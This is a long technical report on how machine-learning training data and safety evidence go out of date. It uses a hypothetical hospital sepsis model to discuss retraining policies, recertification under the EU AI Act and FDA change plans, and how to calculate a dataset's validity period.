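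A model retrained on contaminated records can learn the fault that produced them. RAR is meant to prevent this by checking for frozen or implausible inputs and blocking retraining until the feed recovers. In one test with a temporary fault followed by a real change, it reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a version with a fixed waiting period. However, the researchers built that test after an earlier one showed no benefit, and they chose the timing so that the fixed wait would overlap the real change.

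When the corruption was subtle and permanent, RAR made the wrong choice more often than the policy that retrained at every alarm. RAR scored about 26,000 points lower on a stream of 539,383 cases, or nearly 5 points per 100 cases. It trained on fewer labelled cases, which explains part of the loss. The other policy may also have benefited from retraining on the corrupted inputs, because later inputs had the same fault.

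Contaminated labels are harder to deal with because they can also distort the trial of a new model. If the old model correctly flagged patients and treatment then succeeded, its alarms may look false in the records. A comparison on those records would score a new model higher for no longer flagging such patients.

Retraining only on recent data can also leave out rare cases. Suppose an unusual form of sepsis accounts for 1% of cases. The original 720 cases would include about seven examples, but 60 recent cases would have a 55% chance of including none (0.99⁶⁰). If the new model missed every such patient, its overall sensitivity would fall by at most one percentage point, which an ordinary test would probably not detect. The hospital can keep the old examples in the training set if their labels are still correct, and test the new model on them separately.

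### Rare and severe failures

Most of these comparisons count every error equally, so they are little help in choosing the policy that best prevents a rare disaster. Sadeghian and colleagues caution that their rankings may change if some errors matter more than others. They also measured the largest temporary fall in accuracy, calculated over 500 cases at a time. On one stream of insect sensor data with sudden changes, scheduled retraining had the highest average score but also the largest fall, at 82 percentage points, compared with 61 for the alarm policy.

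Rare outcomes also make alarms less reliable. Dasari left a set of card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, out of the main experiment because the shift in its inputs did not consistently reduce performance. In preliminary tests on these data, ADWIN used up its retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

The cost rule can include severe failures if B is large enough. With C = 10 and B = 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.001. No detector described so far could show that the probability of a harmful shift is that low, so the rule would recommend retraining almost all the time. But a new model might have a severe fault of its own. Let q be the probability of such a fault, and suppose it would also cost B. Retraining now costs C + qB on average, so it is worthwhile only if

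p > C/B + q

If q is 0.02, the threshold is 0.021. The cost of retraining then barely affects the decision, which depends mainly on whether the old model or the new one is more likely to fail badly. If p is 0.05, keeping the model costs 500 on average and retraining costs 210. Restricting the model's use would be better than either if it cost the hospital 100 and avoided the severe failure.

Estimating q is difficult, and a short trial would not help much. The two stages of RAR's trial use 300 and 600 labelled cases by default. If 5% of patients have sepsis, 300 patients would include about 15 with sepsis, and the measured sensitivity would have a standard error of about 0.08, as large as the model's margin. A trial of that size could reveal that a model misses nearly all sepsis cases, but not that it no longer detects a rare form of the disease.

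A safety requirement also limits the trade-offs the hospital can make. If sensitivity must be at least 0.80, the expense of retraining does not justify keeping a model at 0.75. The hospital would have to restrict, repair or withdraw the model, using the cost rule only to choose among options that meet the requirement. While the model still meets the requirement, the rule can help the hospital decide whether an early update is worth the expense and risk.

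## Recertifying after the data or the model changes

When the hospital retrains its sepsis model, the evidence behind the earlier approval applies to the old model, and no assessor has examined the new one. Engineers often present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A new model can invalidate parts of that argument even if it scores better on average.

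Suppose the old model caught 88 of 100 patients with sepsis. Doctors reviewed the 12 it missed and found that all were in intensive care, where nurses would soon have noticed the problem. The safety case therefore included the argument that the misses did little harm. The retrained model catches 90 of the same 100 patients, which raises sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.90. But the ten it misses are on ordinary wards, where staff check less often, so the argument no longer holds.

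Other systems may also depend on how the old model behaved. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses those ratings to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. An update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the second system's developers validated it on the old ratings, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

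### One change traced through the evidence

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that current practice would require a full new assessment after retraining, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. Their earlier method, AMLAS, builds a safety case in six stages. The table follows the hospital's broader definition of sepsis through those stages to show what a full assessment might repeat needlessly.

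| Stage | Effect of the new definition | What the hospital can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model does the same job | The list of hazards, if clinicians confirm that the added cases bring no new ones |
| Requirements | "Sensitivity of at least 0.80" now covers more patients | The figure, if clinicians still accept it |
| Data | Some patients without sepsis now count as having it | All patient records, and the labels of patients who met the old criteria |
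| Model | Retraining can change any of its answers | The training code and the choice of inputs |
| Verification | Old scores describe the old model and the old labels | The test cases, after relabelling |
| Deployment | The number of alarms may change | The link to the hospital's record system, if inputs and outputs keep their format |

The safety case can keep its structure, but any claim that rests on an old score remains unresolved until a new result supports it. Reusing existing labels saves the most work. The new definition of sepsis only adds cases, so clinicians can skip every patient who already counted as having it. Once the labels are right, rerunning the tests takes very little computing time, so there is no good reason to carry over an old score.

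### Reassessing only what changed

Picardi and colleagues propose a process they call transfer assurance, in which developers keep some parts of a safety case fixed and reassess others. The process begins before deployment, when developers go through the assumptions in the safety case and build a monitor for each one whose failure would undermine the argument. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on adult voices needs a monitor that detects when the speaker is not an adult.

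In another of their examples, an object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the safety case assumes that the system will meet the object once every ten hours. If the classifier gets 13% of these objects wrong, it makes a mistake about every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every hour, the classifier would make a mistake about every eight hours at the same accuracy. A monitor that counts predictions of that class could reveal that the object is appearing more often.

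When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how the change affects the safety case. They may restrict the system's use instead of retraining the model. If they do retrain, they choose a method that limits the new assurance work. They might keep most of a neural network fixed and retrain only some layers on the new data. If the new data concern one new type of object, developers would have to justify how they collected and labelled those data, but might not have to repeat the work for the historic data.

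The weak point is the fixed part of the network. Its calculations stay the same, but the retrained layers can turn them into different answers for any input, including familiar ones. Evidence about the model's behaviour therefore cannot be reused, though evidence about the old data can. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally. They also report no trials, so it is unknown how much work the process would save.

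### Finding the claims that no longer hold

Someone still has to work out which claims a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that safety-case maintenance is largely manual, costly and prone to error, and that change-impact analysis tends to be too pessimistic. An analyst who cannot tell whether a claim still holds will usually ask for new evidence as a precaution.

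In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) try to automate part of this work. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. If the camera reports an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle stops unnecessarily. The safety case treats this as harmless because the vehicle behind keeps its distance.

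The researchers turn that claim into a formula. If the gap at the moment of a false detection is at least the braking distance of the vehicle behind, it stays above zero until the first vehicle has stopped. They store the formula in a database with tags such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". When the vehicle moves to another factory, engineers can search for these tags, enter the new distances and recalculate. The software shows failed evidence in red.

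Changes then fall into three levels of difficulty:

1. All the evidence still holds, so engineers only update the stored values. A camera that checks more frames per second, for example, can only shorten the distance the vehicle travels before it stops.
2. Some evidence fails, but more data or other improvements can make it hold again.
3. The structure of the argument no longer fits, and people have to rewrite it.

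However, in logic, an if–then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If vehicles in the new factory follow too closely, the statement about false detections can be true for that reason alone, so the software must check separately that they keep their distance. Similarly, the sepsis model's claim that "sensitivity on the test set is at least 0.80" remains true after the definition of sepsis changes, because sensitivity on the old test set is still 0.88. Only a tag for the definition, added beforehand, would bring the claim to anyone's attention.

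Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype but report no measurements of the time it saves or the effects it misses. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a more cautious scheme that sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and records the resources needed to renew the evidence for each. They have built only the part used before deployment, and tried it on an illustrative example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

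### Updating confidence while the system runs

The methods so far wait for somebody or something to report a change. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead adjust confidence in a claim continually as results arrive. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r results for the claim and s against it,

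belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The three always add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate.

The researchers' example is a traffic cone detector for a vehicle approaching roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then increased the uncertainty because the test data might have had flaws. In use, the software examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

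If the software only added up results, one violation in ten frames would leave belief at 0.956 to three decimal places. The researchers therefore add an immediate penalty, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames, here 1/12. If the penalty moved exactly that share, belief would drop to about 0.88. A recent failure is now visible even after thousands of successes, but the result depends on how severe a penalty the designers chose and is no longer an estimate of recall.

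In simulated drives, belief fell after violations and then recovered slowly. It rose on a drive with no violations, and a short night-time drive left considerable uncertainty. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a real vehicle would not have. The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent, but a parked lorry could hide the same cones for several groups in a row.

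The definition of a violation matters more than the logic. A frame with no cones counts as a success, and so does one in which the detector misses 40% of the cones. A detector that missed 40% in every frame would therefore never cause a violation, and belief in the claim about its recall would keep rising. Herd and Heinemann do say that thresholds may need extensive tuning. The counts should also restart after retraining, because the 2,334 successes were recorded with the old detector.

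### What the AI Act counts as a change

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. The amending law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change this definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

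Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, contains an exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The sepsis model stays fixed between retrains, so it may not count as a system that continues to learn. The hospital's supplier could still rely on Article 3(23), because a retrain that it planned in the initial assessment would not meet the definition of a substantial modification. It is unclear how detailed such a plan must be. CERRE describes a retailer that regularly retrains a recruitment model on the last twelve months of applications, with slight changes in performance across demographic groups, and treats the case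 as an open question. In another of its cases, staff only lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which might change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same.

CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because the more future changes they describe in the first assessment, the fewer will need another. A vague promise to "retrain on recent data" should not exempt later retraining from a new assessment, because the assessor could not have judged its effects. CERRE's paper aims to inform guidelines that the EU's AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. It belongs to a series with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds that the position of medical devices that keep learning is unclear under both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation.

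For systems that need a notified body under the Act itself, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to tell that body about any change that could affect compliance, whether it plans the change or discovers it later. The notified body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the system needs a new assessment.

Under the same annex, if a system does not meet the Act's requirement on training data, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain what is wrong with the data. The provider must then retrain the system before applying again. The Omnibus keeps this rule for products under Section A of Annex I, which for now include medical devices, and adds Annex VII's periodic audits. The rule takes effect only when a notified body examines the data, so a dataset that passed in 2028 could be out of date by 2030 without triggering it.

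### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the agency's current guidance, from August 2025. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, sets out the protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA has approved the plan, changes within it need no further submission. The reasoning resembles that of the EU exemption, but the plan is a defined document with named parts.

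The FDA does not tell manufacturers which thresholds to use. AEGIS is a proposal for turning a plan into explicit rules. Each time the model is retrained, software tests the new version on a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases that is never used for training. The software then approves the model, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the model already in use.

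The researchers tried this on public sepsis records, with 4,067 patients in the fixed set. They rejected any model with a sensitivity below 0.65. They also sent a model to clinical review if its sensitivity was more than 0.015 below the first approved model's 0.723.

| Model | Latest data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original training data | 0.723 | 0.933 | Approve |
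| 1–5 | More patients from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Approve with extra monitoring |
| 7 | Clean records from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with an alarm about the model in use |
| 9 | Clean records from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
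| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and inputs | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with an alarm about the model in use |

By the stated rule, model 8 should also have gone to review, because its sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference. Model 9 caught more sepsis cases than any other model, but it also raised false alarms for 14% of patients without sepsis, compared with 7% for the first model. It still passed every check because the lowest acceptable specificity was 0.60.

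The tolerance of 0.015 is also very small for the amount of evidence. Afdideh and colleagues consider 4,067 patients enough to compare scores directly with thresholds, but sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis. If such patients were as common in the fixed set as in the original training data, there were about 360 of them. Each score would then have a standard error of about 0.024, so chance alone could easily send a model to review.

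The researchers designed models 6 to 10 to trigger every kind of decision, and they describe this as a test of the rules, not of clinical safety. The models also used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so their scores don't measure how well they would give early warning.

### When the product stays the same

All these rules on modifications apply only when the product changes. When the hospital adopts its broader definition of sepsis, sensitivity drops from 0.88 to 0.80, but the supplier has not modified the product. Article 43(4) therefore does not require a new assessment, and a change control plan does not apply.

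Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the product is no longer the one described in the safety case, even though the application's owner has changed nothing. A notified body could treat the update as a change to the system, but a new definition of a disease is harder to classify that way.

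The AI Act covers part of this gap through post-market monitoring. As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements. If it does not, Article 20 requires them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the fall in sensitivity put the system in breach, a supplier that learned of the fall would have to act, even though the model had not changed.

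These duties depend on the supplier discovering a problem. To do that, it needs recent diagnoses, which the hospital holds, and Article 72 does not specify how many cases to label or how often. The European Commission wanted to make post-market monitoring even more flexible when it proposed the Omnibus. A poor result also does not automatically lead to a new decision by an outside assessor. Annex VII requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and allows them to retest certified systems during those audits, but does not require them to do so. Retesting could fill much of the gap if the auditors used current cases.

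American incident reporting has a similar weakness. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices. The review judged the FDA's system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. A gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event, so nobody can report it as one.

The alarm in AEGIS tests the model in use on newly labelled patients and goes off if performance is more than 0.02 to 0.03 below the model's approved score. With enough new diagnoses, a fall from 0.88 to 0.80 would set it off even if nobody had proposed a new model.

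### Renewing the acceptance test

A fixed test set makes it easy to compare successive models, but it can mean testing them on the wrong patients, as AEGIS's second trial shows. The researchers trained models to outline brain tumours on scans and measured the overlap with experts' outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed set held 200 scans taken after treatment, but from the seventh model onwards, the training data also included scans taken before surgery.

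The seventh model scored 0.742 on the fixed set and was approved. The next five scored lower, between 0.698 and 0.723, and were all rejected under the rules for that reason. Meanwhile, scores on the incoming scans rose from 0.892 for the seventh model to 0.931 for the eleventh. The rejections were sensible if a clinic still scans mostly treated patients, but they blocked better models if most of its patients are now scanned before surgery. Scores on the fixed set can't show which is true, so somebody has to compare the set with current patients and replace or relabel cases when they no longer match.

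Repeated use of the fixed set causes a different problem. AEGIS never trains on it, but uses the scores to choose which models to release, which favours models that scored well by chance. Suppose several sepsis models all have a true sensitivity of 0.80, and the hospital tests them on the same 200 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the best of five will score about 0.83 on average and the best of twenty about 0.85. Developers can inflate the score further by studying the failures and fixing the model's errors on those particular cases.

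Inadequate models also get more chances to pass. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.78 has about a 28% chance of scoring at least 0.80 on 200 cases. With five such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. Real versions of a model tend to miss many of the same patients, which makes both effects smaller.

A lucky score can also make it harder for later models to pass, because AEGIS's tumour rule makes each approved score the minimum for the next model. The seventh model's score of 0.742 had a standard error of about 0.022, which is larger than the 0.019 by which the eighth model fell short. Comparing the two models scan by scan would better show whether the difference was real.

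An old test set does not always inflate scores by much. Researchers had used the CoNLL-2003 test set for almost 20 years when Liu and Ritter built a new one, and RoBERTa scored about a point higher on the new test than on the old one. The new test may have been easier for RoBERTa, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an old public test can still rank models usefully.

The simplest protection for a safety decision is to test each model on a fresh set of cases. By the earlier calculation, a model with a true sensitivity of 0.88 needs about 136 confirmed cases for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level. Collecting that many at 20 cases a month takes about seven months per model, and five models would need 680 cases.

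Reusing a test set takes fewer cases if the assessor keeps it secret and limits the number of attempts. If the hospital wants at most a 5% chance of passing any inadequate model in five attempts, the assessor can test each one at the 1% level. The assessor reports only whether a model passed, and retires the set after the first pass. Developers learn only that an attempt failed, so the 5% limit holds even if they change the model in response. Each test now needs about 227 cases for the same 80% chance of success, but one set serves all five attempts. Collecting it would take eleven months, and if the attempts were spread over two more years, the last model would be tested on patients from up to three years earlier, so the set needs an end date as well as a limit on attempts.

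## Setting a validity period for a dataset

No established rule sets an end date for a training dataset. The fixed validity periods in Common Criteria and the AI Act do not depend on the age of data. A developer who wants a date has to work it out from estimates. Some specialists doubt that fixed periods suit AI.

### The case against a uniform term

Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, including engineers, auditors and academic researchers, for a study of AI assessment between August and November 2022. They conclude that an assessment's validity period must depend on the particular system. In one of their examples, a model that perfectly predicted three years ago how many bread rolls to bake is most likely wrong today, even if nobody has changed it.

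They also object to a common reason for granting long periods, that the system has not substantially changed. Certificates under EU data protection law, for example, last three years with yearly checks, as long as there is no such change. This condition makes sense for a filing system, which probably still follows the rules if nobody has altered it. But a model's performance also depends on its inputs, so leaving the model unchanged can make it perform worse. The interviewees said that organisations already avoid retraining because they fear unwanted changes, and a rule that rewards an unchanged model would encourage them to keep avoiding it.

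Measured rates of data aging support the same conclusion as the interviews, which can show what practitioners worry about but not how fast data age. Reddit text about hockey lost its value far faster than text about history, so one validity period could not suit both. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) likewise argues that how fast evidence ages depends on the field and the system. It contrasts a simple classifier in a stable environment with an AI agent in a shifting market. The comparison is plausible, but it cannot show whether the model or the environment matters more, because both differ between the two cases.

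Brecker and colleagues accept validity periods, but want assessors to set one for each system based on how fast its inputs change, how much harm those changes do and how closely someone monitors the system. They do not specify how to convert these factors into a number of months.

### Why a date is still useful

A hospital could instead monitor its model continuously and act only on alarms. The interviewees in 2022 said monitoring tools cost so much that some uses of AI became uneconomic. The tools covered only parts of a system and detected deviations only after they occurred. Tools may have improved since, but a monitor that tracks only inputs cannot detect a change in the definition of sepsis. The interviewees also said that organisations often tolerate declining performance while a system still makes money. Such an organisation is unlikely to review its system unless a review is scheduled.

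Triggers have a similar weakness because somebody has to notice the event. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined fairness audits of language models hosted by outside providers. It found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. Some providers stated notice periods but had not kept to them in either case the study could check. If providers disclosed changes at all, they did so on websites and not in the model's responses. A rule such as "review the evidence when the provider changes the model" might therefore never take effect.

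Organisations also overlook changes in their own systems. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine learning pipelines. Each pipeline lists the files that each step depends on, so that software can reuse a step's old result if none of those files has changed. In 3.3% of the changes, the software would have reused a result even though unlisted code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. The researchers checked 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed 36.

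Public pipelines may be less carefully maintained than a hospital's. But dependencies are easier to find in code, because software can trace which files a program imports, and adding those files automatically cut the 3.3% to 0.4%. No such tool can discover that a dataset's labels depend on a medical committee's definition. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's rule for reusing evidence therefore includes a maximum age as well as a check that the listed dependencies are unchanged, so that a new test is eventually required even if the list is incomplete.

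### Whether the dataset or the model should carry the period

A validity period is arguably better attached to a particular model and use than to the dataset. One name tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 worked well in 2020 and another did not, so no single expiry date would have been right for the dataset. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) notes that a dataset's suitability for a given task may change over time, so validity also depends on the task. For instance, after a hospital changes its definition of sepsis, its old records might still be adequate for predicting how long patients will stay, even if they are no longer adequate for predicting sepsis.

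But if the validity period belonged only to the model, the supplier could restart it by retraining on old data. If the supplier retrained the sepsis model in 2027 on the records from 2022–2024, the new model would get a new period even though the data were older. Several models may also share one dataset, and a new definition affects all of them. The people who maintain the dataset are then best placed to warn its other users.

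A sensible compromise is to set the validity period for a stated use of the dataset, with a stated training method and requirement. The period should start from the dates of the cases, not the date of training. A public dataset's creators cannot give one expiry date because they cannot know every use, but they can publish the collection dates and list the changes that would make the labels out of date.

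### Evidence-expiry conditions

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools and memory. Only 14 of the papers were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. The researchers propose that developers write explicit evidence-expiry conditions, which specify

- what kinds of change invalidate a claim
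- which monitoring signals give enough warning
- what somebody must then test again.

They argue that without such conditions, monitoring can report a change but cannot determine when an approval no longer holds. In their constructed example, a medical agent may give medication advice only if its data are at most 60 minutes old. The evidence for that claim expires if someone changes the 60-minute policy or the format of the tool that supplies the data. They also note that recent data can still be invalid, so an age limit is not enough.

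Mirto and colleagues based this proposal on their reading of the literature and have not tested it. They wrote about agents, but the proposal also suits datasets well because its conditions apply to a claim. For the sepsis dataset, the change would be a new definition of sepsis, the signal would be the hospital's decision to adopt it, and the work would be relabeling the affected patients and repeating the test.

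*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, turns the same idea into a register. Each piece of evidence has an owner, a date, a review-by date and a list of the components it depends on, and may have a final expiry date. Invalidation triggers are compulsory if the claim concerns serious harm. The response to a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the component:

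| Reliance on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

*R-BED* describes these responses as illustrative defaults. The ten kinds of component it lists, such as the model, data, tools and permissions, are all parts of the system, so the hospital would have to add the definition of sepsis to the list. A broader definition would then count as a major change to a critical dependency and invalidate the evidence, while replacing a laboratory analyser with a similar one might only require a retest. The table also has no rule for a long series of very small changes, such as a patient population that gets slightly older every year. *R-BED* leaves each organisation to set a limit on those.

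A system may still be safe after the evidence for its safety becomes invalid. For example, a shift can invalidate the tests behind a warning threshold without necessarily making operation unsafe (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*). An expiry condition should therefore end reliance on the affected evidence, and the possible harm should determine whether the model is restricted or withdrawn.

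A dataset's validity period needs an end date even if certain events also trigger revalidation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends that every AI governance document declare which events require revalidation, what time limit applies regardless of events, and who must start the work. The idea comes from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, which requires applicants to show that an earlier approval still holds. According to the paper, no current AI governance instrument contains such a declaration. The AI Act has some of the elements, since its certificates have end dates and providers must report certain changes.

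### What dataset documentation asks for

Forms for documenting datasets include related questions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) asks creators whether they will update a dataset, how often, and how they will tell users that an older version is obsolete. *Data Cards* (2022) asks how long users may keep a dataset and when they must delete it. Retention limits can protect the people in the records, but they have little to do with whether the data is still valid. A hospital might be free to keep records that no longer describe its patients, or have to delete some that are still accurate.

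*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a form for datasets labelled by crowd workers, comes closest to a list of triggers. It asks whether a change in any condition or definition could make the dataset less useful, and mentions that medical standards may change. A careful answer for the sepsis data would have named the definition of sepsis. None of these questions asks for a deadline for rechecking the data.

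ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) lists "currentness" among the inherent characteristics of data, alongside accuracy and completeness. Measuring currentness helps, but someone still has to decide how old is too old for a particular use. For road vehicles and aircraft, any limit in ISO/PAS 8800 or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's AI guidance would matter more than one the developers calculated themselves.

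Users cannot count on a warning when a dataset becomes unsuitable. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there was no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. It cites a study of six prominent withdrawals in which three of the datasets disappeared without a stated reason.

### How long a dataset can be invalid without anyone noticing

The proof-test formula for shutdown valves can help to choose a validity period, because a dataset, like a valve, can fail without anyone noticing. The illustration below uses invented figures and is not an established method.

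Let r be the number of harmful shifts a year, meaning changes large enough to make the dataset invalid. Let c be the share of those shifts that a routine review can reveal, T the time between reviews and L the time between full renewals. In a full renewal, clinicians label current patients from every important group under current definitions, and the developers replace whatever no longer fits. As with the valve,

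share of time invalid and unnoticed ≈ crT/2 + (1 − c)rL/2

Suppose there are 0.2 harmful shifts a year, or one every five years on average, and reviews can reveal 80% of them. With quarterly reviews and a full renewal every four years, the formula gives

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25/2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10

The dataset would be invalid without anyone knowing for about 10% of the time.

| Routine reviews | Full renewal | From shifts that reviews can reveal | From other shifts | Total |
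|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | Every 4 years | 2.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Monthly | Every 4 years | 0.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Quarterly | Every 2 years | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Monthly reviews triple the routine work but reduce the share of time with an unnoticed shift by only 1.3 percentage points, because most of that time comes from shifts that reviews cannot detect. Renewing the dataset twice as often reduces the share by 4 points.

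The 80% is a generous assumption. At 20 sepsis cases a month, a quarter brings 60 new cases, which give a test only about an even chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.80. Reviewers therefore cannot rely on each quarter's new diagnoses alone, and also have to check whether definitions, equipment, treatments or referral patterns have changed.

The formula also assumes that r stays constant. On the first day, a shift has to lower sensitivity by at least 0.08 to break the requirement. If sensitivity also falls by 0.02 a year, a shift that lowers it by 0.03 is enough after two and a half years. Smaller shifts are probably more common, so r is likely to rise as the dataset ages.

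Finally, the result excludes the time between finding a shift and replacing the model. Reviews would reveal about 0.16 shifts a year. If the hospital takes six months to replace the model and keeps using it meanwhile, it will use a model it knows is inadequate for about another 8% of the time. A plan for the validity period should therefore include what staff will do until the replacement is ready.

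### A period for the sepsis dataset

The first of two limits on the hospital's dataset comes from gradual decline. By the earlier estimate, a loss of 0.02 a year would use up the margin in four years. Detecting a fall to 0.80 takes about six months, and preparing and approving a replacement might take another six. Subtracting that year leaves three years.

The other limit comes from sudden shifts that nobody notices. Suppose the hospital and its assessor accept unnoticed invalidity for at most 7% of the time. This figure is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no calculation can supply. With quarterly reviews and the other figures unchanged,

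0.02 + 0.02L ≤ 0.07

so L can be at most 2.5 years. This is shorter than three years, so the validity period is 2.5 years.

The validity period runs from the records' average date, about 1 July 2023, to 31 December 2025. A hospital that installs the model in January 2025 can use it for one year before the evidence needs renewal, while one that installs it in July 2025 can use it for six months.

If sensitivity has fallen at the forecast rate, testing the model on current patients before installation would move the end date only six months later, because a test cannot restore the margin already lost. The test, in January 2025, would measure a sensitivity of about 0.85. The remaining margin of 0.05 would last 2.5 years, or 1.5 after subtracting the year for detection and replacement, so the new end date would be the middle of 2026.

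### The validity statement

The hospital can now put the period in a statement together with the conditions that it depends on. The entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Warning staff of sepsis among the hospital's inpatients |
| Dataset | Version 1 of the patient records from January 2022 to December 2024, labelled under the old definition of sepsis |
| Training method | The method used for the tested model; any other method needs a new statement |
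| Requirement | Sensitivity of at least 0.80 |
| Evidence and margin | Sensitivity of 0.88 on records held back from the same years; margin of 0.08, with an expected loss of 0.02 a year |
| Monitors | Monthly comparison of inputs with the same month in earlier years; monthly label-free estimate of sensitivity; continuous random audit of diagnoses |
| Triggers for immediate review | A new definition of sepsis; a new laboratory analyser or change of units; a new treatment that alters blood results; patients aged 75 or over reaching 40% of sepsis cases; an alarm from the audit |
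| Review dates | 31 March, 30 June and 30 September 2025 |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2025 |
| Responsible person | The hospital's clinical safety officer, who starts each review and may restrict the model at any time |
| Consequence of expiry | Staff screen every patient by the hospital's standard method, and the model may run only as an addition until renewal |

The version number matters because copies of a dataset can differ. *Benchmark Data Repositories* gives the example of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements that researchers used for years before someone discovered that several widely published versions disagreed. This statement includes the definition of sepsis both in the description of the labels and among the triggers. If the hospital adopts the broader definition in May 2025, the officer must order a review immediately, even though the expiry date is seven months away.

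When a dataset expires, the required response has to be something staff can carry out. Switching the model off without a substitute could harm patients, so an officer would be tempted to extend the expiry date. Returning to the standard screening method makes the date practical to enforce.

Renewal may be difficult even if the forecast is right. By the end of 2025, sensitivity would be about 0.83. The hospital would need about 1,055 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is still above 0.80. Collecting them would take more than four years. Nine hospitals of the same size could do it in about six months if they used the same model and definitions. Otherwise, the hospital would probably have to retrain the model to raise sensitivity further above 0.80, or accept weaker evidence. It should make that choice well before the expiry date.

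### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 2.5 years looks more precise than it is. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Limit from gradual decline | Limit from unnoticed shifts | Validity period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Sensitivity falls by 0.034 a year | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Sensitivity falls by 0.006 a year | 12 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
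| Detection and replacement take 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 0.1 harmful shifts a year | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |
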